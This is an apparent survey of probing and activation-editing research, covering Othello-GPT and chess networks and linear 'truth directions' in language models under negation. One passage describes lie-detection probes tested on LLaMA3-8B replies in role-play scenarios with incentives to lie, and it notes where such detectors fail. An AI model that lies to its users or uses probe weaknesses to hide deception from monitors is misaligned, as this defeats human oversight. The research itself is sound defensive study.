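Both lists have N entries, so each wrong move displaces a right one and produces two errors. A mean of 0.12 errors therefore implies mistakes in at most 6% of cases. The baseline is a null intervention, in which the activations are left unchanged but the predictions are still scored against the altered board. It gives only two to three errors per case because changing one disc leaves most legal moves unchanged.

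Li and colleagues built one set of 1,000 cases from boards that legal play can reach and another from boards that it cannot. With their edits, the errors per case were 0.12 on the first set and 0.06 on the second, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the null intervention. The second set is the stricter test because the network cannot have learned from its training games which moves follow a board that legal play cannot reach.

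### From gradient descent to vector addition

Li and colleagues made their edits by gradient descent through the nonlinear colour probe:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's cross-entropy loss with the altered board as the correct answer, and α is the step size. Nanda thought the results were strong evidence that the network used what the probe had found, but he distrusted the method because gradient descent can push a network far from its normal behaviour.

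Nanda's own first edits were much simpler. He reversed the sign of the activations' component along the direction from "yours" to "mine" for one square, after layer 4. This worked on the first attempt. Later examples needed a larger multiplier or an edit at layer 3, and flipping two discs at once worked less well. He examined only individual cases and called this the weakest part of his investigation.

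Nanda and colleagues then ran the full test on 1,000 cases. At every layer they added a multiple of the linear probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. They compared this with the gradient edit and got these mean errors:

| Change to the board | Null intervention | Gradient edit, nonlinear probe | Vector addition, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
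| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Removing a disc gave the lowest error, but that result doesn't help us choose between the two targets, because an empty square has the same label in both. The relevant result is the error of 0.10 for flipped discs.

Nanda and colleagues also tested the vector for "flipped on this move". Subtracting it for a disc that the latest move had flipped reduced the mean error from 1.686 to 0.486. The network seems to use its record of flips as well, although up to a quarter of these edits still produced a mistake.

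In 2026, Lee and colleagues repeated the vector edits and compared them with edits based on their tensor product probe. Both methods brought errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. But for each edited square in every test case, the researchers tried ten strengths. Their result shows that a suitable strength usually exists, which is a weaker finding than success with one fixed strength.

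### Why both edits can work

The two kinds of edit come from probes for different variables, yet they flip discs about equally well. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the nonlinear probe computes colour from ownership and the turn, as Nanda conjectured. Let m and s be the activation vector's coordinates along the ownership direction w and the turn direction u, and let the probe's score for black be s·m. The gradient of that score is

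∇(s·m) = s·w + m·u

An edit towards black pushes the activations towards +w ("mine") on black's turn, when s is +1, and towards −w ("yours") on white's turn, when s is −1. The first term is therefore the same ownership vector that Nanda and colleagues add, with the sign already adjusted for the turn. The second term changes the record of whose turn it is, which would spoil the predicted moves if the change were large. If the probe works this way, the gradient edit succeeds because ownership has a linear code, so its success is not evidence for a nonlinear one. Comparing the gradients with the ownership vectors would show how much the two edits overlap.

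The low error count from vector addition does not by itself show which description of the board the network relies on. Later layers might combine ownership with the turn to get colour, and then work out the legal moves from the colours. Changing a disc's owner would then also change its computed colour, so the predicted moves would still be correct.

### Testing the sign

A better test would add the vector for "mine on D3" on both players' turns, in positions where the opponent has a disc on D3. If the edited layers store ownership, the network should predict moves as if D3 had turned black when black is to move, and white when white is to move. If they store colour along a fixed direction, the vector should produce the same colour on both turns.

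Editing along the direction from a linear black/white probe, with the same length and at the same layers, would be a useful control. It should leave the error near that of the null intervention, given the results in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). There, a linear probe for colour was 74.5% accurate on an Othello network's activations, while a probe given only a record of disc placements, without the flips, reached 76.8%. Adding the activations to the record did not improve accuracy. For ownership, the record alone gave 80.8% and the activations gave 98.6%. So the colour direction reflects little beyond where players have put discs. It may also contain some information about the turn, so an edit along it could change the moves by disrupting the network's information about whose turn it is. Scoring the moves against the altered board would reveal this.

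The error counts from Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues and Lee and colleagues are averages over all test positions. They do not separate black's turns from white's, and the comparisons do not include the black/white direction. Nanda's first edits cannot replace the sign test, because reversing a coordinate has the same effect whichever way the direction points:

x′ = x − 2(d·x)d

Replacing d with −d changes nothing. His closest result concerns decoding: the probes he trained on odd and even moves had nearly opposite directions.

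Even so, the average of 0.10 errors is good indirect evidence for a side-relative code. If the "mine" vector had worked on one player's turns and pushed the wrong way on the other's, the wrong-way edits would have left the disc as it was, giving about 2.7 errors each. With a mean of 0.10, fewer than 4% of the edits could have failed this way. The vector must therefore have worked on both players' turns, unless nearly all the test positions had the same player to move, which seems unlikely. Publishing the errors separately for each player would provide direct evidence.

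### Edits at different layers

Othello-GPT can undo an edit to its activations. In one example, Li and colleagues edited the activations after the fifth layer to change the colour of the disc on C4, and the probe on the sixth layer read the original colour again. The edit changes only the latest position in the sequence, so later attention heads can still bring in the old state of the board from earlier positions. When they also edited later layers, the network stopped restoring the original colour.

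The starting layer also matters. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing the last five of the eight layers. Editing the first layers interferes with activations that do not yet contain a reliable representation of the board. Editing only the deepest layers changes what the probe reads but leaves the network too little computation to work out new moves.

Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from earlier layers survives in the residual stream, or that later parts of the network compensate for the edit. A possible cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Nanda notes that dropout encourages networks to keep redundant copies of information.

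Hazineh and colleagues edited activations in their own networks, one layer at a time. From a given position, they took two legal moves, ran the network on the game with the second move, and edited its activations to represent the board after the first. If the network used the edited board, its scores for the next move should have resembled those it gave when the first move was really played. They measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games.

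The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the moves, although linear probes decoded the board there with close to their best accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the network has finished computing the board state by the middle layers and uses it there.

They also found no effect in a one-layer network, and infer that the network does not use its linear board code. That conclusion may be too strong. After the final layer, only one matrix multiplication remains before the move scores. Legality requires particular combinations of "mine" and "yours" along a line, which a weighted sum cannot detect in general. The network must therefore have detected these combinations already, so an edit at that stage comes too late. A better test of the one-layer network would change the activations between its attention heads and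 its MLP.

### Removing a chess piece

Karvonen ran a similar test on his two chess networks, using vectors from the linear probes. He let the network choose a move, then deleted the piece it wanted to move. For a pawn on c2, for example, he removed the pawn from the board and subtracted the vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. He then sampled five new moves in each of 5,000 positions. The table gives the percentage of legal moves:

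| Network | Edited? | Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | No | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | No | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without the edit, the network often tried to move the missing piece, so merely discouraging those moves would account for part of the improvement. But the figures also contain evidence that the network treated the square as empty. For the 16-layer network, 14.6% of the moves after the edit were illegal on the original board, and only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one. If both figures describe the same moves, at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone, as a queen's move to the vacated square would be. The corresponding minimum for the 8-layer network is 8.6%.

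Karvonen's edit to remove the pawn on c2 also made the probe read the other pawns less distinctly. Choosing a separate edit strength for each move raised the share of legal moves to about 98%, so some of the failures came from using the same strength for every move.

Edits to a single layer of the 8-layer network produced these percentages of legal moves on the altered board:

| Edited layer | Legal moves |
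|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

In the first two layers, the edit did worse than no edit, which gives 41.0%. By the last layer it had almost no effect, as in the Othello networks. Editing the best single layer came within five points of editing several layers. Karvonen trained his networks without dropout, which may explain why editing one layer worked nearly as well, though his experiments don't isolate that cause.

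These edits show that the chess networks use their board code, but they cannot show whether the code is side-relative. Karvonen used separate vectors for white's turns and black's turns, and he deleted pieces rather than changing their owner. A sign test in chess would have to turn one player's knight into the other's and use the same vector on both players' turns.

### Heads and neurons that follow the player to move

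Edits change the network from outside, so it also helps to examine the network's own parts. In the first layer of Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads that attend only to moves by the player about to move, and three that attend only to the opponent's. These heads switch between odd and even moves each turn, as a side-relative computation requires, whereas a head that tracked black would always attend to the odd-numbered moves.

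In the network of Hazineh and colleagues, such heads are the majority in each of the first six layers, but only 22% of the seventh and 27% of the eighth. These are also the two layers where edits to the board had no effect. This fits the view that the network has mostly finished using the board by then, although attention patterns show only where a head gets its information.

Neurons that respond to ownership, such as Nanda's number 1393, provide evidence about what happens to that information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how common such neurons are by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts a neuron's activity from the answers to a series of at most four questions about who owned each square, which move a player had just made and which discs that move had flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in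 layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity.

For each square, the team then chose a pattern of three squares in a line that makes a move there legal, and found the neurons whose trees responded to it. They set those neurons to zero in positions where the move was legal because of that pattern and, as a control, in positions where it was legal because of a different pattern. Outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the test positions and 8% of the controls. The neurons therefore contribute to the particular rule that their trees describe. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in the other two thirds of the test positions, so other parts of the network must support it too.

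Singh and colleagues gave their trees only side-relative labels. Fitting the same trees to black and white discs would be a neuron-level control. If the neurons follow ownership, trees fitted to disc color without being given whose turn it is should do much worse.

Other neurons help write the board code. Singh and colleagues describe one, reported in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. It then marks squares along that row as "theirs", from the point of view of the next player, whose opponent has just moved.

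### Deleting the code and retraining the probe

If the network kept several copies of the board, an edit to one could miss the copy it uses. Singh and colleagues looked for other copies after layer 5. They trained a probe for each square, deleted the two directions it used to tell the three states apart, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as random. They conclude that the network has only one linear code for the board.

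The 33% accuracy is puzzling, because always guessing "empty" would be right about 47% of the time. It would make sense if the accuracy gave equal weight to the three states, but the experimenters do not say that it does. A complete loss of information would also be surprising, since the neighbouring squares can still be decoded and contain some information about the missing one.

Experiments on other tasks gave the opposite result. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks to follow the depth of nested brackets and to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Deleting a probe's direction did not stop a new probe from reading the same variable. In a transformer trained on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after. Jiang illustrates the reason with a network that stores a variable y twice:

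h = (y, y)

If a network holds two copies of a variable and the researcher deletes the one the first probe reads, a new probe can still read the other. The network's performance may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy the network uses.

Jiang's remedy is to delete one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, and then check how well the network still performs its task. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% of its original value, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. In the Othello ablation, Singh and colleagues measured what a new probe could read but not which moves the network made. If they deleted everything that a linear probe could use to find the owner of D3, the network should fail on moves that depend on D3 but not on others.

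### Moves that appear before the board

If the network always worked out its moves from the board, it would have to compute the board first. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final output matrix to every layer to find the earliest one that gave the right set of moves. From about the 30th move of the game, the right set of moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end.

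The network might not need all 64 squares to find its moves, so a looser test required only 90% of the board to be correct, and a second required only the squares that made the legal moves possible. The moves still often came first. One explanation is that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves.

Editing the board still worked. In 1,000 positions after move 30, vector edits left an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 for the null intervention. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network runs several computations in parallel, or makes a rough prediction early and corrects it using the board. Hazineh and colleagues found weaker effects late in the game, but they edited only one layer at a time and measured the outcome differently.

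### Edits that succeed for the wrong reason

Jiang summarises a 2024 warning by Makelov and others that an edit can change the output as if a feature had changed, while working through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose the probe's vector combines one direction that varies with ownership but isn't used by any later layer, and a second that later layers use but that hardly varies in ordinary games. The probe would succeed because of the first direction and the edit because of the second, although neither would be a code for ownership that the network uses.

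Evidence from neurons makes it unlikely that a dormant pathway fully explains why the edits work in Othello-GPT. Many neurons respond to the owners of particular squares during ordinary games, and switching them off affects the moves that their rules predict. Neither finding depends on an artificial push towards "mine". It would still be useful to limit each edit to the difference that normally separates "mine" from "yours" along the vector. If edits of that size work, researchers have less reason to suspect a dormant pathway.

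Sutter and others argued in 2025 that if researchers may use any nonlinear map to match activations to variables, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. With a flexible enough map, a researcher making a nonlinear edit could find activations that produce the desired moves and label them "the board with D3 flipped", even if the network had no such variable.

Li's gradient edit is much more constrained than that. Its probe learned to recognise boards and never received the network's move predictions, so it wasn't trained to produce the right moves. Vector addition is more constrained still, because it uses one fixed direction for each square and state at a given layer. But restricting edits to fixed directions relies on an assumption about how the network stores information. Successful edits show that those directions are enough to change the moves, but they don't rule out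 an additional nonlinear code that no one has tried to edit.

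## Truth directions once negation is modelled

Researchers have also looked for a linear representation of truth in language models. A probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true might reveal when the model's output contradicts its internal representation. Early truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". The later explanation has the same algebra as the Othello case, with negation in place of whose turn it is, but the fix was different.

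### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell had proposed the same year. A language model reads statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the probe predicts from the activations near the end of each one whether it is true. Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 60 layers. They trained probes on almost entirely affirmative statements about several topics, then tested them on a topic they had left out and on negated versions of its statements. A second set of probes also trained on some negated statements. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

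| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | All affirmative, plus negated company statements | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
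| Negated companies | All affirmative, plus negated facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 50%. Five of the six results from probes trained without negated statements are below that. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth itself.

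The probes were nonlinear, with three hidden layers, so they could have learned to combine truth with polarity from suitable training data. Affirmative statements alone were not enough, because their polarity never changes. The second set of probes, used for the test on negated facts, had little more to learn from, since Levinstein and Herrmann added only 550 negated statements to about 16,000 others, or roughly 3% of the total. The training data also included the affirmative form of every test statement, with the opposite label, so a probe that repeated a memorised label would have got the test statement wrong.

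Scores below 50% also narrow down what the first probes had learned. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and contains no negation" as one candidate. A probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%. A probe that scores 37% must rely on something whose relation to truth reverses when "not" appears.

They had no more success with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. CCS trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation, so that the two probabilities in each pair are confident and add up to one. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect whether a statement was negated, which also produces confident probabilities that add up to about one.

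Levinstein and Herrmann had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation. Equal averages would stop a linear probe from separating the groups, but the probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer, which could pick up other differences.

### Training on affirmative and negated statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark examined LLaMA-2 activations for 1,496 statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and for the same statements with "not" added. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along a clear direction within each set, but the angle between the two directions changed with depth. The directions were opposite in the early layers, roughly perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

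Marks and Tegmark suggested that two features could produce this pattern. One, such as truth, separates true from false in the same direction in both sets. The other, such as a close association between the city and the country, correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Across the city statements, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish vocabulary, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

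A probe that detects only how likely the text is would therefore fail on negation in the way that Levinstein and Herrmann observed. But the models must represent more than likelihood. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely nonfactual text, the probes classified truth poorly overall, and worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated.

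If the second feature is the problem, training on both sets should cancel it. The probes did generalise better when the city data included negated statements, mainly because they improved on negated statements about Spanish words. Number comparisons had a similar effect without any "not". Probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" did better than probes trained only on the first kind. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the probes trained on both were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish vocabulary, which is unrelated to comparing numbers. A feature that merely accompanies truth in one dataset would be unlikely to transfer so well. It remained unclear whether the models had one general truth direction or a separate one for each kind of statement.

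### A general term and a polarity-sensitive term

In 2024, Bürger and colleagues turned the idea of two features into the two-term equation, with polarity as the context variable:

activation ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μᵢ is the average for dataset i, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one.

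They chose t_G and t_P by least squares, which minimises the squared distance between the actual activations and those the equation gives. If the four combinations of τ and p are equally common, t_G is proportional to the sum of the separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, and t_P is proportional to their difference.

The product τ·p is +1 for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, which are the statements that would be true without any "not". For example, τ·p is +1 for "Paris is not in France" because Paris is in France. The polarity-sensitive direction therefore encodes whether the underlying fact holds, which is close to the association that Marks and Tegmark described.

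A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the sum of t_G and t_P. If the two are perpendicular, a true statement scores |t_G|² + |t_P|² when it is affirmative and |t_G|² − |t_P|² when it is negated, relative to its dataset's average. Three examples show what this does to the probe's reliability:

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | AUROC on negated statements |
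|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +10 | +8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | +8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | +13 | −5 | 0.21 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. The last column is calculated assuming an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative statements and normally distributed noise that is equally large for both polarities.

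Bürger and colleagues tested the equation mainly on the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, using layer 12. Along t_G, true and false statements of both polarities separated with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to one for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones, as expected if the product has its own direction.

They also checked how many directions it takes to describe the data. For each topic and polarity, they subtracted the dataset's average activation and then averaged the true and false activations separately. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on these averages. The first two components accounted for more than 60% of the variance. The first was nearly parallel to t_G and the second to t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German added no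 clear third component. Similar pairs of directions appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families. In the raw activations, though, the two components accounted for only about 10% of the variance, because most of that variance comes from topic, wording and other properties.

### Did the polarity term help, or the broader data?

Bürger and colleagues used this result to build a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It first estimates t_G from the equation, then uses logistic regression to find a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It projects each activation onto both directions and trains a second logistic regression on the two resulting numbers. The polarity direction, which is not t_P, lets the classifier use a different threshold for negated statements, whose scores along t_G are shifted slightly.

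They compared TTPD with three methods trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. One test left out each topic in turn. In the other, LLaMA3-8B played roles such as an estate agent selling a house, sometimes with an incentive to lie about a termite problem. The probes had to distinguish 49 unambiguous lies from 55 unambiguous truthful replies. These were the accuracies in 2024, in per cent:

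| Method | Unseen topics | Lies and truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| Difference of averages | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 |

Ordinary logistic regression, which has no explicit term for polarity, did slightly better than TTPD on unseen topics, so broader training data were enough for that test. Bürger and colleagues found further evidence for this when they set p to zero throughout, which removes the polarity term from the equation. The single direction they learned from affirmative statements about cities failed on negated statements, but adding negated statements to the training data fixed the problem.

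The third method, difference of averages, suggests that the polarity term explains only a small part of TTPD's 15-point lead over logistic regression on lies. With balanced polarity, the difference of averages contains no t_P term, so the method uses practically the same direction as TTPD. TTPD also adjusts the threshold, which added 3.3 points on lies and 1.7 on unseen topics. The other 11.5 points of the lead on lies are the gap between difference of averages and logistic regression, neither of which models polarity.

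Bürger and colleagues attribute the weakness of logistic regression to learning the direction and the threshold together. The direction it learned separated lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with about 1.00 for t_G. Most of the improvement thus came from training on both affirmative and negated statements and from estimating the direction by averaging. The equation was useful mainly for explaining why the training data had to include negated statements.

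The test on lies was also small. The 104 replies came from 52 scenarios, with four replies generated for each, and one member of the team sorted them by hand. Logistic regression classified 57% of the lies correctly, with a standard deviation of 26 points between training runs. On 18 more ambiguous lies, TTPD got 59% right and logistic regression 68%. A probe could also have detected the incentive to lie instead of the lie. When the model was honest despite an incentive, TTPD was right 82% of the time, but there were only six such replies.

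A probe can find a direction that separates true from false statements and still misclassify some of them because its threshold is wrong. TTPD misclassified about 200 statements about cities, all of them false, because the threshold it had learned from other topics was in the wrong place. True and false city statements separated perfectly along t_G. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not reflect these errors, which matter when deciding whether a single reply is a lie.

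### Why pooling helps for truth and hurts for disc colour

For an Othello disc, colour has no direction of its own, or at most a faint one. For truth, both terms are substantial. Combining the two contexts in one training set therefore has opposite effects:

| Target | Trained in one context | Trained in both contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of an Othello disc | Nearly perfect in that context, reversed in the other | About 75% of squares |
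| Truth of a statement | Good in that context, unreliable in the other | About 94% of statements |

In Othello, pooling black's and white's turns cancels the part of the encoding that the probe needs, whereas pooling affirmative and negated statements cancels the part that interferes with the probe and leaves t_G. Truth was therefore a suitable target from the beginning, but researchers also needed to vary or model a second variable.

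This falls short of a full reversal by the definition used for Othello, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were nonlinear, later groups kept the same labels, and most of the networks were different. But the distinction between the two cases can depend on the layer, even within one network. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where the affirmative and negated directions are opposite, truth behaves like disc colour. If the opposition were complete, a linear probe trained on both polarities would fail in those layers, but one trained to predict whether the statement would be true without "not" would succeed. A researcher who probed only those layers might conclude that truth is not linearly represented.

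Networks can also differ in what counts as a negation. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", as if "smaller" worked like "not". In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements of both kinds separate along t_G but not along t_P. A sentence's grammar is therefore only a guide to the value of the context variable inside the network.

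### Stronger models and negation

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the failure on negated statements came from the probes or the language models. They trained three kinds of linear probe and one nonlinear probe on affirmative statements, then tested them on negated statements about the same topic. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

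| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

Differences between the probes became negligible in the stronger models. The probes also did not create the direction themselves, since on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights they reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 for statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. Bao and colleagues argue that weaker models represent truth inconsistently across negation, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probing method.

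In the two-term equation, a probe trained on affirmative statements scores above 0.5 on negated ones whenever t_G is longer than t_P. Passing their test therefore means that the general term is the stronger one, but a model can fail and still have a general term. Llama-2-13B-chat failed on two topics, yet Bürger's group found a general truth direction in that model. The table is still good evidence that the balance shifts towards t_G in more capable models, although 0.5 is a low threshold and the models differ in generation and training as well as size.

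*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a July 2026 preprint by independent researcher Francesco Karim Vicidomini, contains an example of a model that would fail the test but still has a general direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the same negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, so if they are equally long, t_P must be about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

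That ratio predicts an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated statements if the noise is the same for both polarities. The measured value was lower, so the simple model predicts the reversal but underestimates its size. The model also predicts that t_P will be the largest source of truth-related variation. Vicidomini confirmed this by analysing the differences between true and false statements of both polarities, without using labels for which were negated. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G came first instead, which fits the trend Bao's group reported.

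### One direction is not enough for every kind of statement

Truth involves at least two directions. Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the activations and trained a new linear classifier on what was left. It could still separate true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, so the model also had features that correlate with truth only within a topic. When they added statements joined by "and" to the training data, the new classifier worked on joined statements about other topics. Joined statements may therefore involve a further direction, though this direction made little difference to accuracy.

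Vicidomini measured how much a single direction misses by comparing it with a linear probe that can use all the activations. His test statements were affirmative and came in pairs that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Statements | Single direction | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
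| CounterFact, many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

He concludes that truth is spread over more directions when the model doesn't know the facts, and that the direction varies with the type of material. The first conclusion rests on a gap that grows by only 0.011, and there were only 45 pairs of well-known facts. The second has more support, since the gap is more than three times as large for the mixture as for CounterFact alone. But without a result for TruthfulQA alone, we can't tell whether mixing caused the increase or a single direction does badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

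The measured number of directions also depends on which token the activations are taken from. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and took the activations there, so both sentences in a pair had the same last token. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false. The average gap across six models then fell from 0.094 to 0.016, and truth looked almost one-dimensional because the single direction could identify the word.

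Truth directions also have to transfer from isolated sentences to the situations where people would use them. Bao and colleagues report that probes trained on simple statements transfer to question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. Transfer to role-play is harder. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier linear probes on replies from "anti-factual" personas, and its subtitle includes the phrase "role-play failures and spurious correlations". One of the eight probes was trained on both affirmative and negated facts, as recommended by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger's group.

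Training a probe on negated statements cannot prepare it for personas, because the speaker's role never varies in those data. When a model plays someone who believes the Earth is flat, a sentence can be false but match what the character believes. If the network's representation of truth changes with the role, the probe will again mix a general truth signal with one that depends on context, and researchers will have to vary the role in the training data as they did the polarity.

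### Changing truth and polarity inside the model

To test whether the models use the truth directions, Marks and Tegmark showed them a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". They added a truth vector to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats a false statement like a true one, or the reverse. The vectors in this table are differences between average activations:

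| Source of the vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The edited statements were all affirmative, so both t_G and t_P should have pointed from false to true. The vector from affirmative city statements contains both directions, but adding negated statements removes most of t_P. The vector that included negated statements had the larger effect in all four comparisons, which suggests that the models' answers depend mainly on the general direction, t_G.

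Marks and Tegmark were surprised that training on both kinds of comparison weakened the edit in the 13-billion-parameter model. The two-term equation could explain this. In that model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" are opposite, so averaging over both gives a short vector, which has little effect when added. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the directions point the same way, and training on both hardly changed the edit's effect. Repeating the edit with vectors of equal length would test this explanation.

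None of these edits involved a negated statement, so they don't include an equivalent of the Othello sign test. Adding t_G should push the model towards "TRUE" for both polarities. If the model uses t_P, adding it should push the model towards "TRUE" for affirmative statements and "FALSE" for negated ones; otherwise it should have little effect. Bürger and colleagues left interventions on their two directions to future work.

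The nearest causal evidence on polarity comes from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, not whether it is true of the world. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave two models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA". The answer is unknown if the two sentences describe different events. Otherwise, the claim is true if their polarities agree and false if they differ. Agreement is the product of the two polarities, so it has the same form as disc colour in Othello.

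For each variable, the team searched for a 64-dimensional part of the activations that they could copy from one prompt to another to transfer the variable's value. They scored each part by how often the model then gave the expected answer, taking the worst result over several control conditions. At the last token of the claim, the scores in per cent were:

| Variable | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
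| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 88.1 |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Whether the events match | 88.4 | 90.7 |

By the time the models answer, the scores for the separate polarities had fallen to between 13% and 52%, while agreement stayed above 99%. The models seem to compute the two polarities first and then carry forward their product. The part for agreement, which the team learned from sentences with "did not", also worked for "never" and "failed to", so it does not depend on a particular negation word.

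The encoding of polarity agreement depended on the context. When Doan and colleagues copied it from a prompt in which the events did not match into one in which they did, the answer changed almost regardless of the copied value. When the copied value was the same as the original, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. Models may compute agreement only when the events match, or they may encode it differently when they don't. Even for matching events, agreement always coincides with the answer "true", so the edit may have transferred the model's decision rather than a separate representation of agreement.

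## Syntax: choosing which function of the parse tree to probe

Syntax relates words to one another, unlike the colour of a disc or the truth of a statement, which is a property of one item. To probe for syntax, a researcher must first turn a whole parse tree into numbers, and the choice of numbers affects how well the probe works.

A dependency parse attaches every word in a sentence, except one called the root, to another word called its head. In "The cat chases the mouse", the root is "chases". "Cat" attaches to it as its subject and "mouse" as its object, and each "the" attaches to the noun that follows. These links form a tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cat" is one link from "chases" and two from "mouse".

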